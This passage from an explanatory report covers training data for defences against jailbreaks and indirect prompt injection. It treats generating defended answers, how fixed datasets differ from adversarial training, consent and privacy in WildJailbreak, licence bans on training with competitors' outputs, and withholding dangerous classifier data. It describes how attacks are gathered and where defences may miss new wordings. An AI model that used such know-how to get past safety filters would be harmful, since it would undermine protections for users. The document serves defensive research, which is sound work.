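The model generates both answers, so nobody has to write or label anything. Answers from another source might also teach it a new style or new mistakes, whereas training on its own answers changes little except which instruction it follows. The random position guards against the failure that Howe and colleagues found, in which a defence learned for one position did not work at another. The defended model costs no more to run than the original, while a separate filter adds to the cost of every request.

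This recipe differs from adversarial training in the strict sense because it creates all the altered texts before training starts, whereas PGD and GCG generate new attacks against the current model in every round. An attacker who studies the finished model might therefore find wordings that the training set didn't cover. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses the same threat to Google's Gemini models.

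### Permission to use people's chats

WildJailbreak depended on conversations that users had agreed to share, drawn from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a free website whose terms allowed release. People who accept such offers may not be typical users, and Jiang and colleagues note that they could find only tactics that appear in these two collections.

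Taking only the tactics from users' attacks also reduced the privacy problem. The training prompts are new texts written by models, so they are unlikely to contain a user's personal details.

Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations but don't always have the right to train on them. Anthropic tested its 2025 filters on real Claude traffic but trained them on harmless conversations it bought from contractors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the filters.

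Anthropic made such data easier to obtain in August 2025, when it announced that it would train on consumer users' chats unless they opted out. It would also keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not affect business customers. Anthropic said one reason for it was to detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms. The same month, Google told Gemini users that it would use a sample of their uploads to improve its services unless they turned a setting off. OpenAI already trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations by default.

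Someone planning an attack has good reason to opt out. But Anthropic's terms let it use conversations flagged for safety review even when the user has opted out, so it keeps access to many of the attacks. The change mainly gives it harmless conversations, which it needs as much as attacks to train its filters. Outside researchers gain nothing, because the companies do not publish these chats.

### Training on another company's outputs

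Model-generated attacks raise a contractual problem that human-written ones don't. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 generated much of WildJailbreak, including the refusals that a chatbot trained on it would learn to imitate.

An academic experiment is unlikely to compete with OpenAI, but a company that trains a commercial chatbot on the same data might. It is unclear whether the ban applies to a company that only downloaded the dataset and didn't use OpenAI's models to make it. It is also unclear whether a separate safety filter would count as competing, since OpenAI offers moderation tools.

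Developers can avoid the question by generating attacks with models under more permissive licences. Jiang and colleagues wrote some of their attacks with Mixtral, whose licence has no such ban. Peng and colleagues used Llama 3.1. Meta lets developers train other models on Llama 3.1's output if the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama".

Most released chatbots are trained to refuse requests for harmful text, so they may not write attacks even if their licences allow it. Sharma and colleagues had access to an internal version of Claude without that training, and even it sometimes refused. Researchers elsewhere have to use weaker or less suitable models.

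### Data too dangerous to publish

An output classifier has to learn from harmful answers, and a large collection of accurate answers about chemical weapons would itself be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues published their constitution for chemical weapons but not the texts generated from it, and they withheld some details of the method for security reasons. Other developers can write similar rules and generate their own data, but they can't check Anthropic's data for errors or measure how much of it the classifiers needed.

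WildJailbreak was easier to release because it pairs harmful requests with refusals and therefore contains few harmful answers. The requests can still make other chatbots misbehave, so Jiang and colleagues planned to give access only to researchers who accept the dataset's terms and explain why they need it. They considered the added risk small compared with the benefit, partly because leading developers keep their safety training data secret even when they release their models.
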